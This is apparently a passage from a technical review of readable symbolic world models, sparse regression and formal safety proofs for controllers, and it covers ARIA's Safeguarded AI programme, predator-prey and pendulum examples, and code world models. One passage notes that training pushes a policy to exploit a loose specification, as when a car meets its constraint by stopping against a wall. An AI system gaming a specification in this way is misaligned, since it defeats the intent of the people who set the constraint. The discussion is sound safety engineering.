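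Omohundro was right about the mathematics, since AI systems can now find many proofs that used to need specialists, as LLM2Cert showed for barrier functions. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but his main concern was the earlier work of building the model and writing the specification, where faster proofs help much less. This concern is smaller for cars and drones than for viruses, because the equations are well known and engineers can measure the constants. It grows when a controller has to deal with weather, worn parts or people.

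### When the specification is wrong

Even if the model is perfect, the constraint can be wrong. The car's constraint was that its gap to the wall must never be negative, and in one of the earlier runs the car satisfied it by stopping with its bumper touching the wall. The proof is correct, but the constraint allows a stop that few owners would want.

Training makes this outcome more likely, because it rewards the policy for performance and so tends to push the system to the edge of whatever the constraint allows. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Requiring a gap of at least 1 metre would fix this case. But if the car could also steer, it could satisfy that constraint by turning onto the pavement, since it covers only the distance to the wall.

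Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. It is hard to define mathematically when a camera system has recognised a pedestrian correctly, but much easier to define a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find situations in which two versions disagree. A reviewer could then judge specific cases, such as a car stopped against a wall, as Hurley and colleagues also suggest.

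### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA aimed to show that an AI system with quantitative safety guarantees could improve on existing operations in at least one real domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. Nine teams received funding to work towards such applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

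The plan has since changed twice. ARIA first cancelled a strand that would have developed specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for building models and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

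ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems. Still, the move leaves the harder part of the original idea largely untested. Software is easier to prove things about because a program is already a system of symbols, and engineers can specify exactly what each instruction does. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), by Nora Ammann, the current director, describes a precedent, an earlier US programme whose verified flight-control software withstood attacks by expert hackers, including on a helicopter that carries people. That result concerned the software's security and did not prove that the helicopter would fly safely in all weather. Such proofs have also taken a lot of work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

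The physical projects have reported preparatory work and new control methods, but no completed demonstration of a physical system with a safety guarantee. A drug supply chain team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes an electricity grid project that produced a learning method for coordinating devices such as car batteries and heat pumps. The project also showed that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by adjusting their power use. Its summary mentions no safety proof for either method.

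The programme is due to end in 2027. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup certified as one system. It also acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. ARIA is funding research on software to help them, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It has not decided whether to open another round of funding for applications in 2027.

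## Can a readable model be reused by other control methods?

Gorodetskiy and colleagues listed reuse as one benefit of a symbolic dynamics model. An engineer who has equations for a system can give them to a new control method instead of collecting data again. How useful this is depends on what each method needs from a model and whether a neural network could supply it.

| Control method | What it needs from the model |
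|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic regulator | A linear approximation near one target state |
| Model predictive control | Fast repeated predictions, and usually their gradients |
| Reinforcement learning | Large amounts of cheap simulated experience |
| Symbolic planner | The conditions for each action and the facts it changes |

### From an equation to a feedback gain

A linear-quadratic regulator measures how far each state variable is from its target and multiplies these deviations by fixed numbers, called gains. The gains minimise a running cost that adds up squared deviations and squared actions. An engineer needs a linear model to calculate the gains.

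Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control*, use a pair of equations that are easy to linearise by hand. With x prey, y predators and a manager who adds predators at a rate u (or removes them, if u is negative), the populations follow

dx/dt = 0.5x − 0.025xy

dy/dt = −0.5y + 0.005xy + u.

Without a manager, the populations stay constant at 100 prey and 20 predators, but from other starting points they rise and fall in cycles. To hold them at the balance point, let p = x − 100 and q = y − 20 be the deviations. Substituting these into the equations gives

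dp/dt = −2.5q − 0.025pq

dq/dt = 0.1p + 0.005pq + u.

Near the balance point, p and q are small, so their product is much smaller. Linearising means dropping the two terms in pq. The approximation gets worse farther from the balance point. In the first equation, the dropped term is p/100 of the term that remains, so with 10 extra prey the error is 10 per cent.

Suppose that the running cost is p² + q² + 0.5u². The best linear rule has the form u = k₁p − k₂q, and the standard method for finding the gains (solving a Riccati equation) reduces here to

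k₁² + 0.2k₁ = 2 and k₂² = 2 + 5k₁.

The positive solutions are k₁ ≈ 1.32 and k₂ ≈ 2.93. With 110 prey and 20 predators, the manager adds predators at a rate of 13.2. Near the target, deviations shrink by about three quarters per unit of time.

The readable form is mostly a convenience here, because software can also differentiate a neural network automatically and calculate gains from the result. But the network's balance point must be in the right place, and the network Kaiser and colleagues trained on this system left the populations slightly off target.

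### Planning again at every step

The regulator ignores limits. With 120 prey it would add predators at a rate of 26.4, but Kaiser and colleagues allow at most 20. Model predictive control can respect such limits because it plans ahead:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use the model to predict what different sequences of actions would do over the next few steps.
3. Choose the sequence with the lowest predicted cost among those that stay within the limits.
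4. Carry out only its first action, then start again from step 1.

For the two populations, the controller plans five steps ahead, or half a unit of time, and has to keep at least 10 predators alive. An optimiser may try hundreds of action sequences for every decision, so a slow model can make the method unusable. Gradients help by showing how changing each action would affect the objective.

Kaiser and colleagues compared sparse equations, linear models and small neural networks in this role, using the same optimiser for all three. The sparse equations and the network controlled the populations about equally well, but the equations ran 37 times faster. Some of this gap may come from the software, since a network with ten neurons needs only about 50 multiplications per prediction.

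The difference in data requirements was clearer. A sparse model fitted to as few as 14 measurements gave better control than the best network, which was trained on 1,000. When the team added noise half as large as the populations' own variation, the sparse method needed about 200 measurements, and the networks got much worse. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables, eight noisy measurements were enough for a nearly optimal sparse model. With enough data, the networks could match its control, but the sparse model still ran 21 times faster. For a simulated F-8 fighter aircraft, the network needed 250,000 measurements from 250 short flights, while the sparse model needed 10,000 from one flight.

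In the hardest task, the controller had to treat a simulated HIV infection by switching a drug on and off so that the immune system came to control the virus. It succeeded with the sparse model, even with measurements of only three of the five variables. With the network, it gave the drug continuously and failed, and larger networks and more data did not help much. But it also succeeded with a linear model that used past measurements as well as current ones, so the task did not require a short non-linear equation.

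All four of these systems are polynomial, and the sparse method chose its terms from a list of polynomials. It could therefore recover the exact equations, an advantage it would not have with most machines. The networks were also tiny by current standards. The results show how well sparse models do when the list of candidates contains the correct terms.

An inaccurate model can still be useful for control, because the controller measures the state again at every step and corrects earlier mistakes. Kaiser and colleagues found that a controller using a linear model could stabilise the Lorenz system even though the model predicted it badly. Good control is therefore weak evidence that a model's equations are correct, and an engineer who plans to use them in a safety proof needs to check them separately.

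### Data from one controller can mislead another

Kaiser and colleagues also describe a problem that could ruin an attempt at reuse. Suppose that the true system is

dx/dt = x + u,

and that engineers record it only while a controller applies u = −2x. In every recording, dx/dt = −x. The equation dx/dt = −x fits the data perfectly and has fewer terms than the true one, so a method that favours short equations would tend to prefer it. According to this equation, the system settles down by itself. If a second controller relies on it and sets u to zero to save energy, x grows exponentially.

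A neural network trained on the same recordings would have the same problem, because the data don't separate the effect of the action from the system's own behaviour. Adding random noise or an occasional large disturbance to the actions during recording fixes this. An engineer who wants to reuse a model should therefore ask which controller was running when the data were collected. With a readable equation, the engineer can suspect the problem from seeing that the action, u, is missing.

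### Practising inside the model

A reinforcement learner can use a model as a practice environment. In *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025) fit an ensemble of sparse models to some initial data and train a neural policy inside them. They run the policy briefly in the real environment, add the new data, refit the models and continue training. The "real" environments in their experiments are detailed simulators, some of them very slow.

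On five tasks, this took 10 to 100 times fewer real interactions than PPO, a standard method that learns without a model. It took about 100 times fewer on the hanging-pole task (swing-up) and about 14 times fewer on a simulated wing hit by a gust, which cut training on the wing from 185 hours to 14. One step of the wing simulator takes about 45 seconds on four graphics processors, while the fitted polynomials take a few milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

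None of the five environments has exactly polynomial dynamics, so these results remove some of the doubt about Kaiser and colleagues' experiments. The polynomials only had to be accurate enough to train a policy, but even that required refitting. For example, the first swing-up model put the upright balance point in slightly the wrong place, so a policy trained only in that model would have driven the pole to the wrong angle and never balanced it.

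The swing-up experiment also includes one of the fairer comparisons between equations and networks. When the team kept the training procedure but replaced the sparse models with neural ones, the policy failed to learn the task with the same small amount of data. An established method with an ensemble of neural models also failed. Zolman and colleagues suspect that the networks would have succeeded with much more data. Readable linear models failed too, because a linear model cannot describe a pole with balance points at both the top and the bottom. The sparse models seem to need less data because they fit a small number of well-chosen coefficients, not because anyone reads them.

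On the cylinder in flowing fluid, results varied widely between agents. An earlier version of the work by Zolman and colleagues reports that the best agent trained with sparse models cut drag by 8.7 per cent after 4,600 real interactions, while the best PPO agent cut it by 8.9 per cent after 100,000, about 20 times as many. After 13,000 interactions, the better half of the 20 agents trained with sparse models had overtaken the best PPO agent, but the worst quarter did badly. The fitted models can diverge quickly, especially early in training, and then they reward the policy for the wrong behaviour. A poor starting point for the policy network makes this worse. The team suggests training many agents together and discarding the weak ones, which is reasonable in a simulator, but on a physical machine each weak agent would have to fail before anyone could discard it.

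Other groups have reported similar reductions in data. *Learning from Less* (Dixit et al., 2025) fitted a sparse model of MountainCar to 75 interactions and one of LunarLander to 1,000. Policies trained in these models performed about as well as those trained in the original simulators. *Interpretable and efficient data-driven discovery and control of distributed systems* (Wolf, Botteghi and Manzoni, 2025) describes a method that needed less data than a model-free one on two fluid-flow problems. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Maran, Tedeschi and colleagues) proves the first limits on how much reward a learner loses while discovering sparse non-linear dynamics.

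### Models for symbolic planners

A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It describes each situation as a list of facts, and each action by its preconditions and effects. For a warehouse robot, the action "carry the box from A to B" might look like this:

- preconditions: the robot is at A, the box is at A, and B is empty;
- facts that become true: the robot is at B, the box is at B, and A is empty;
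- facts that stop being true: the robot is at A, the box is at A, and B is empty.

Given such symbolic descriptions, a general planner can work out a delivery without any training. It can't use an ordinary neural network instead, because the network predicts the next state but doesn't list the conditions under which an action is possible.

In the MIT doctoral thesis *Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models*, Hunt (2024) argues that symbolic models are easier to verify, work with more general planners and need less data than neural ones. One of the thesis's three projects is a planner for systems that mix discrete events with continuous change, and it plans more efficiently by using the event structure written in the model. Another project uses a symbolic model to keep a reinforcement learner safe during training, and the third builds a model from observations by combining symbolic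 and neural methods.

Researchers can also learn the action descriptions from data. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns preconditions and effects from pictures taken before and after each action, then gives them to a standard planner. On object-rearrangement tasks, it planned long action sequences better than methods that predict future images or search through a neural network's internal states. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) takes a similar approach using pretrained vision-language models.

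Language models can write the descriptions too, but *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that their rules may contradict each other. Small omissions are also dangerous. If the model leaves out the condition that B must be empty, the planner may find a plan that follows the written rules but drops one box on top of another. A warehouse worker could spot the missing condition by reading the rule.

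### World models written as code

A more flexible option is to have a language model write the world model as an ordinary computer program. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that such a program gives the same answer every time, and that people can inspect, replay and verify it separately from the language model. It can also take little compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, makes no language model calls while planning, because it only runs the Python code that the language model wrote.

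Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind on ten games, four of them invented for the study. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of each game and records of five random playthroughs, and asked it to write the game in Python. Software turned every recorded move into a test. When the program failed a test, the language model received the error message and tried again.

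Several methods could use the finished program. For games with no hidden information, the team used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations before each move. For card games, they used a variant that also guesses the hidden cards, and in further experiments they trained policies inside the programs with PPO. In nine of the ten games, the player that used the program to search for moves beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as a search that used the game's true code.

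The programs were not always correct. Gin rummy has a complicated scoring procedure, and after 500 attempts the program predicted only 79 or 75 per cent of new moves correctly (the paper gives both figures in different places). It was competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro only because Gemini played very badly.

Passing every test did not guarantee a correct program either. In a harder version of the experiment, the records left out all hidden information, and the language model also had to write code to reconstruct it. For a bargaining game, this code passed every test made from the recorded games but failed about a third of the tests made from new ones. As Lehrach and colleagues also caution, a planner that relies on such a program to avoid forbidden moves is only as reliable as the program.

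Early programs of this kind described only text-based and grid-based worlds. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends them to less regular environments by combining many small programs, each covering one part of the world's behaviour.

The benefit may shrink as language models improve. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of an AI agent on 25 puzzle games whose rules the agent had to discover by playing. All four could write and run code. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a runnable model of it, the third also had to simplify that model regularly, and the fourth also had to check that the model reproduced every past observation exactly.

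Requiring a runnable model did not always help. With GPT-5.5, agents that kept only text notes scored higher than agents that also kept an unchecked model. Agents with checked models always came first, sometimes by a small margin, but they used far more computing power. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, agents with text notes and agents with checked models both finished every level. The agents with checked models needed over 50 per cent fewer moves than people, compared with 41 per cent fewer for the agents with notes.

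These results suggest that checking a model against experience helps more than writing it as code. But a verifier can't analyse text notes, so proving safety would still require the runnable model, even if the agent could finish the game without it.

### Neural models are reusable too

Neural world models have a longer record in planning than programs written by AI. MuZero, a system from DeepMind, plans in board games and Atari games with a network that predicts rewards, the value of a position and promising moves. Dreamer trains its policy on runs simulated by a neural model, much as Zolman and colleagues do with a polynomial model. TD-MPC2 uses a neural model for a form of model predictive control. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts what a click on a web page would do before the agent clicks, and the agent plans again after every step.

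Wu and colleagues showed that verifiers can also work with neural models. Shen and Chou's tool computes gradients through the reachable sets of neural dynamics. So of the four methods in the table, only the symbolic planner cannot use an ordinary neural model.

A neural model can be hard to reuse for a different goal, however. MuZero's network predicts only what it needs for its own reward. Suppose engineers train such a network for a car whose reward depends on arriving on time, and later want the car to stay at least 1 metre from any wall. The network doesn't predict the distance to the wall, so they have nothing to apply the constraint to. With equations for the distance and the speed, they could write down the new constraint and start planning or verifying at once. A neural network that predicts the distance and the speed would also work, because its outputs are quantities people can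 name, even if nobody can read how it computes them.

Equations have an advantage over neural models when a known part of the system changes. In the predator-prey example, suppose a disease raises the predators' death rate from 0.5 to 0.6. An engineer can change that one number, find the new balance point at 120 prey and 20 predators, and recalculate the gains without new data. A neural model has no single weight for the death rate, so the engineer would have to collect data and retrain it, unless its designers had made the death rate an input and varied it in training.

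Sparse models also have a clear advantage when data are scarce or the computer is small, as on a drone that has just lost part of a wing, because they can be refitted from a few measurements and run quickly on cheap hardware. This advantage mostly disappears if engineers have a good simulator, plenty of recordings and a fast processor.

A safety proof does not carry over when a model is reused with a different controller, because someone has to verify the new closed loop from the beginning. The old error margin may not hold either, since optimisers and reinforcement learners tend to favour states where the model predicts better outcomes than the real system produces. Model predictive control is also harder to review because it solves a new optimisation problem at every step, so even if the model is a two-line equation, there is no short policy to read.

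## Does a readable model reveal the physics of the environment?

A readable equation may explain the physics of an environment, or it may only predict the environment's behavior. Gorodetskiy and colleagues hoped that engineers could learn how an environment works by reading a model's equations. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also gave the paths of objects that nobody had observed. Brunton and colleagues, who developed the sparse regression method SINDy, point out that engineers could not have landed a spacecraft on the moon with Kepler's model alone.

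### Equations that match the physics

With clean data and well-chosen variables, sparse regression often finds the true equations. The Lorenz system, the chaotic model of convection, follows

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

With a dictionary of constant, linear and quadratic terms, these three equations have 30 possible coefficients, only seven of which should be non-zero. SINDy identifies those seven.

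Fitting a readable model can also reveal how a control signal acts on a system. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, tested this on a predator-prey model in which the signal enters the equations as u². From noiseless data, their method recovered the equations almost to the limit of the computer's precision. When they left the signal out of the candidate terms, the fitted model was unstable.

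The hanging-pole task gives a more realistic example. With θ for the pole's angle from upright, ω for its angular velocity, x for the cart's position and u for the push, the final equation that Zolman and colleagues fitted for the pole was

ω′ = ω + 0.148 sin θ − 0.142u cos θ + 0.005xu − 0.007x²u + 0.004xu cos θ.

One time step is 0.01 seconds, so the sin θ term is an angular acceleration of 14.8 sin θ. An engineer would recognise it, because gravity gives 14.7 sin θ for a uniform rod one metre long on a fixed pivot. The next term is the effect of the push. The team noticed that the fitted equations are close to a single step of the true equations of motion, calculated as if the rates of change stayed constant during the step.

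A reader can also find faults in the equations. The last three terms depend on the cart's position, which should make no difference on a level track. With the cart at x = −1 and the pole upright, they strengthen the push by 11 per cent. The equation for the cart leaves out the pole's force on the cart, although a swinging pole does pull on it. Part of that force is proportional to ω² sin θ, a term the team's quadratic dictionary didn't contain. The policy learned to swing the pole up anyway, but a proof that the cart stays on its track would need a margin for the missing force.

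The team also fitted a formula for the reward in Swimmer, a task in which a simulated robot made of linked segments has to move forward. The robot's measurements did not include the velocity of its centre. The formula was

r = 0.917v − 0.086θ₁² + 0.141v²,

where v is the forward velocity of the leading segment and θ₁ is an angle. At low speeds the first term dominates, so the reward is roughly forward velocity, as it should be. But the v² term means that, when θ₁ is zero, the formula also rewards moving backwards at any speed above 6.5. The team's fitted model allowed speeds of up to 10.

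### A pendulum without a sine

These fits worked because the dictionaries contained most of the right terms. Suppose an engineer records a pendulum whose angle θ from its lowest point reaches 1 radian (57 degrees) on either side. In suitable units its acceleration is −sin θ, but the dictionary contains only powers of θ. Since sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120 − …, a regression that favours few terms will return something close to −(θ − θ³/6).

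| Angle (radians) | sin θ | θ − θ³/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −1.5 |

Within the recorded range, the error is below 1 per cent. At 3 radians, the formula has the wrong sign, so the model predicts that a pendulum released there will accelerate upwards, whereas a real one falls back towards the bottom. The model also puts the upper balance point at √6, or about 2.45 radians (140 degrees), instead of 180 degrees. Testing the formula on more swings of the same size would not reveal these errors. Adding the θ⁵ term improves the value at 3 radians to 0.525, but the formula still fails further out.

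Even if the dictionary includes sin θ, the regression may not select it. At half a radian, sin θ and its cubic approximation differ by less than 0.0003, so when the swings are small, even slight noise can hide the difference.

Zolman and colleagues avoided this problem by describing the pole with sin θ and cos θ instead of θ, which they could do because they already knew that it rotates. Their choice had a side effect. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the dictionary could express the same force in several ways, and the cart's equation contains

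0.063u + 0.032u cos²θ + 0.030u sin²θ.

This looks as if the push depends on the pole's angle, but the sum stays between 0.093u and 0.095u at every angle.

Whether a short law exists can depend on the choice of variables. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical mechanical neural network in Kepler's time that learns where Mars appears in the sky on each date. The network could fit the curve piece by piece without representing an ellipse. A network that represented positions relative to the Sun could describe the whole orbit by its period, shape and orientation.

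*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that every learning method needs built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely, so researchers can only choose which assumptions to make. A strict assumption can cause problems even when the physics obeys it. For example, a model that enforces a symmetry exactly can't fit the data if the detector's limited resolution breaks that symmetry.

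Noise is a further problem because laws of motion describe accelerations, which engineers usually have to calculate from positions. If a sensor measures the pole's angle every 0.01 seconds with a typical error of 0.001 radians, an acceleration calculated from three successive readings has a typical error of about 24 radians per second squared. This is more than the largest acceleration gravity can give the pole. Smoothing the data reduces the error but can also blur real changes.

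### What the recordings cannot settle

Sometimes even perfect measurements fit several laws. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a fixed centre at radius 1. Its acceleration towards the centre could be 1/r², as with gravity, or r, as with a spring. Both equal 1 at radius 1, so both laws produce the same circular orbit, and we can't distinguish them from a recording of that orbit, however long it is.

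Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 can distinguish the two laws instead, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like pull. Yuan and Liu calculated how many releases it would take to identify the law with a 1 per cent chance of error, using a sensor with a typical error of 0.1. It would take 179 releases when measuring the radius after 0.2 units of time, but three when measuring it after 0.6.

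An unknown sensor scale can make it impossible for any experiment of this kind to determine the true state. In a simplified version of another of their examples, the true position follows dx/dt = −x + gu, and the sensor reads y = x/g. The readings then follow dy/dt = −y + u, whatever the value of g. With a constant u = 1, the reading always settles at 1, while the true position settles at g, which could be 0.8 or 1.25. If the safety constraint is x ≤ 1, the system is safe in the first case and unsafe in the second, although the equation for the readings is exactly right in both. One accurate reading at a known position other than zero would be enough to determine g.

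Feedback control can also hide the dynamics, as Kaiser and colleagues warn. In the earlier example of this problem, the true system was dx/dt = x + u and the controller always applied u = −2x, so the recordings also fitted dx/dt = −x. They fit infinitely many other equations too. Since u + 2x is zero in every recording, an engineer can add any multiple of it without changing the fit:

dx/dt = x + u + c(u + 2x).

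Setting c = −0.5, for example, gives dx/dt = 0.5u, a system that stays still without control, whereas the true one runs away.

The remedy is to disturb the control signal, which Brunton and colleagues tested on the Lorenz system in a 2016 paper. They added random noise to a feedback controller's signal while recording, then replaced the controller with a regular oscillation. The fitted model correctly predicted the system's response. Such disturbances may be risky on a real machine, and a cautious controller keeps the system away from dangerous states, where an accurate model matters most.

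Even with the right experiments, accuracy can take a lot of experimental effort. Yuan and Liu considered laws of any form, subject only to limits on their size and on how sharply they vary. In the worst case, halving the typical error multiplies the effort required by 2^(d+4), where d is the number of state and action variables. The factor is 32 for a single variable and 512 for cart-pole, which has four state variables and one action. Sparse regression avoids much of this effort by assuming that the equation is short and uses terms from the dictionary, so its accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds.

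### A network that predicts orbits

Neural networks can also predict well without recovering a law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its task was to predict the next positions of the planets and their sun from earlier positions recorded at regular intervals. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999, so its typical error was less than 1 per cent of the spread in the positions.

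The team then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would need only a few examples. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

Researchers trained a predictive model on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems, then searched for a formula that matched its output to see what law its predictions implied. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They repeated the search on five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

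The strange formulas are probably not laws that the network uses internally. The search returns the best formula it can find even when the predictions follow no simple rule, and the first formula doesn't include distance. But the experiment does show that accurate orbit prediction did not give the network a consistent basis for predicting forces.

Later work suggests that the training set-up was partly responsible. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting values. Neighbouring positions therefore began as unrelated symbols, and the trained network had only partly learned which were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from building up.

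They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100, they could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the results were reversed, and R² for the force rose to about 0.999. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

2r₂ − r₁ + aΔt²,

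where r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions and a is the acceleration. A network that sees only these two positions has nothing left to work out except the acceleration.

The networks given more positions predicted orbits better because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Choosing the best predictor would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's. The experiment was also easier than the original because it used the same gravitational strength in every system and a single time interval. A network may not use a quantity that researchers can read from its activity. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based version would work better in unfamiliar situations.

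In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and added physics to the training. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

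More accurate forecasts were not always more consistent with the physics. When the team built the geometry of pairs of bodies into a related network, its squared error fell from 0.20 to 0.06, but its predicted angular momentum drifted more. They also repeated a version of the force test. The force always points towards the star, so a network can predict its direction without inferring masses, which may be hard to do from positions alone. The cosine between the predicted and true directions averaged only 0.34 for the plain network and 0.54 for the best version, where 1 is perfect.

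### Programs that search for laws

Some systems, such as *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), look for physical laws explicitly. *AI-Newton* was given 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, all with noisy measurements. It starts with only positions, times and the set-up of each experiment, and defines new quantities as it needs them. For example, it can define a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a certain spring.

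The system also extends laws that fail. It finds that total kinetic energy stays constant when balls collide elastically but not when a spring is involved, so it searches for a simple term that would restore the law and finds the energy stored in the spring. Repeating this for gravity leads to the general law of energy conservation. On average, a run produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law.

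Fang and colleagues describe this as discovery without prior physical knowledge, but people chose the experiments, several of which isolate a single effect, and decided what counts as a ball or a spring. An engineer with recordings of a working machine rarely has such tidy data.

Language models can now choose experiments themselves. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), they investigate simulated worlds, some with unfamiliar physics, and write the law they find as a program with an explanation. In one world, after up to 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that attraction falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r².

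*LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes AI agents that propose laws and software that fits those laws to the data. In one run, the agents' best law explained about 94 per cent of the motion, and they had proposed its form in 18 of 38 attempts. The system then tested a correction to the inverse-square force on a subset of simpler motion, where a term in 1/r^3.4 removed almost all the remaining error. This is good evidence that the force needs some correction, but an exponent of 3 or 4 might fit nearly as well over a narrow range of distances.

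Choosing experiments addresses the problem that Yuan and Liu describe, at least in simulation. An experimenter can start a simulated planet anywhere, but can't safely start a real car at 30 m/s a few metres from a wall.

### How much physics a proof needs

A safety proof does not require the true law, only predictions whose errors stay within known limits wherever the proof relies on them. The cubic formula for the pendulum is wrong as physics, but it differs from the sine by less than 0.01 for angles up to 1 radian. Suppose that someone releases a frictionless pendulum from rest at 0.9 radians, and an engineer who knows only this limit on the error wants to prove that it never reaches 1 radian. According to the cubic model, its energy is

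E = ω²/2 + θ²/2 − θ⁴/24.

The pendulum starts with an energy of 0.378 and needs at least 0.458 to reach an angle of 1 radian. The model's error can add at most 0.01 to the energy per radian of travel, so the pendulum would have to travel at least 8 radians to gain the missing 0.08. Each swing covers less than 2 radians, so the first four swings are safe.

The limit on the error alone does not bound later swings, because a small force that always pushed in the direction of motion could build them up. But if the real force depends only on the angle, the error removes on the way back any energy it adds on the way out. It can then raise the starting energy by at most 0.009 and lower the energy needed to reach 1 radian by at most 0.01. The pendulum is still short by about 0.06, so it never reaches that angle, however long it swings.

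The proof did not require the engineer to know that the force was a sine. The difference between the cubic and the sine would matter if someone reused the equation for a pendulum that has to swing to the top.

Physical understanding also helps when the system changes. Christou and colleagues trained a model to predict a damped pendulum's motion from images, using the standard equations of mechanics with learned functions for the forces. When they lengthened the rod, the error in predicted acceleration rose from 0.41 to 2.74 radians per second squared, because the model had no input for length. The fitted equation for the hanging pole has no symbol for length either, only the number 0.148. But an engineer who recognises that number as the effect of gravity on a rod knows that it is inversely proportional to the rod's length, so lengthening the rod from 1 metre to 1.2 metres would reduce it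 to about 0.123. The equation does not supply this knowledge of mechanics, and an engineer without it would have to collect new data.

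## Do the benefits survive cameras, many variables and large neural networks?

Most controllers with safety proofs steer systems with two to ten named state variables, such as speed or angle. A robot that tidies a kitchen receives camera images instead, and a full description of its state would include every object it might knock over.

### What grows with the number of variables

Sparse regression starts from a list of candidate terms. With n variables, there are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 constant, linear and quadratic terms, or (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 if the list includes cubic terms. Each state variable needs its own equation, so the number of coefficients grows even faster. The last column shows how many boxes a verifier has to check if it halves every variable's range once.

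| Variables | Terms up to quadratic | Terms up to cubic | Coefficients in all cubic equations | Boxes after one cut per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 35 | 140 | 16 |
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 | 35,420 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 | about 17.7 million | about 10³⁰ |

With 100 variables and terms up to cubic, each equation has 176,851 candidate terms, and an ordinary least-squares fit has no unique answer until engineers have recorded at least that many transitions. Knowledge of the system can shorten the list. If each variable depends only on itself and four neighbours, as in a long chain of linked parts, each equation needs only 56 candidates, however long the chain is. A verifier can also leave out variables that don't matter, such as the cart's position in the proof about the pole. But VESPA's verifier usually ran out of memory on cart-pole, which has only four variables.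 None of the simple policies that Kohler and colleagues trained could solve Seaquest, which has 180.

Images have many more variables. A 96 × 96 greyscale image has 9,216 pixel values, which give more than 42 million polynomial terms of degree two or lower. Even if someone could fit equations with that many terms, the equations would relate the brightness of some pixels to that of others, and no term would represent a car or a pedestrian.

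### Why there is no formula for a pedestrian

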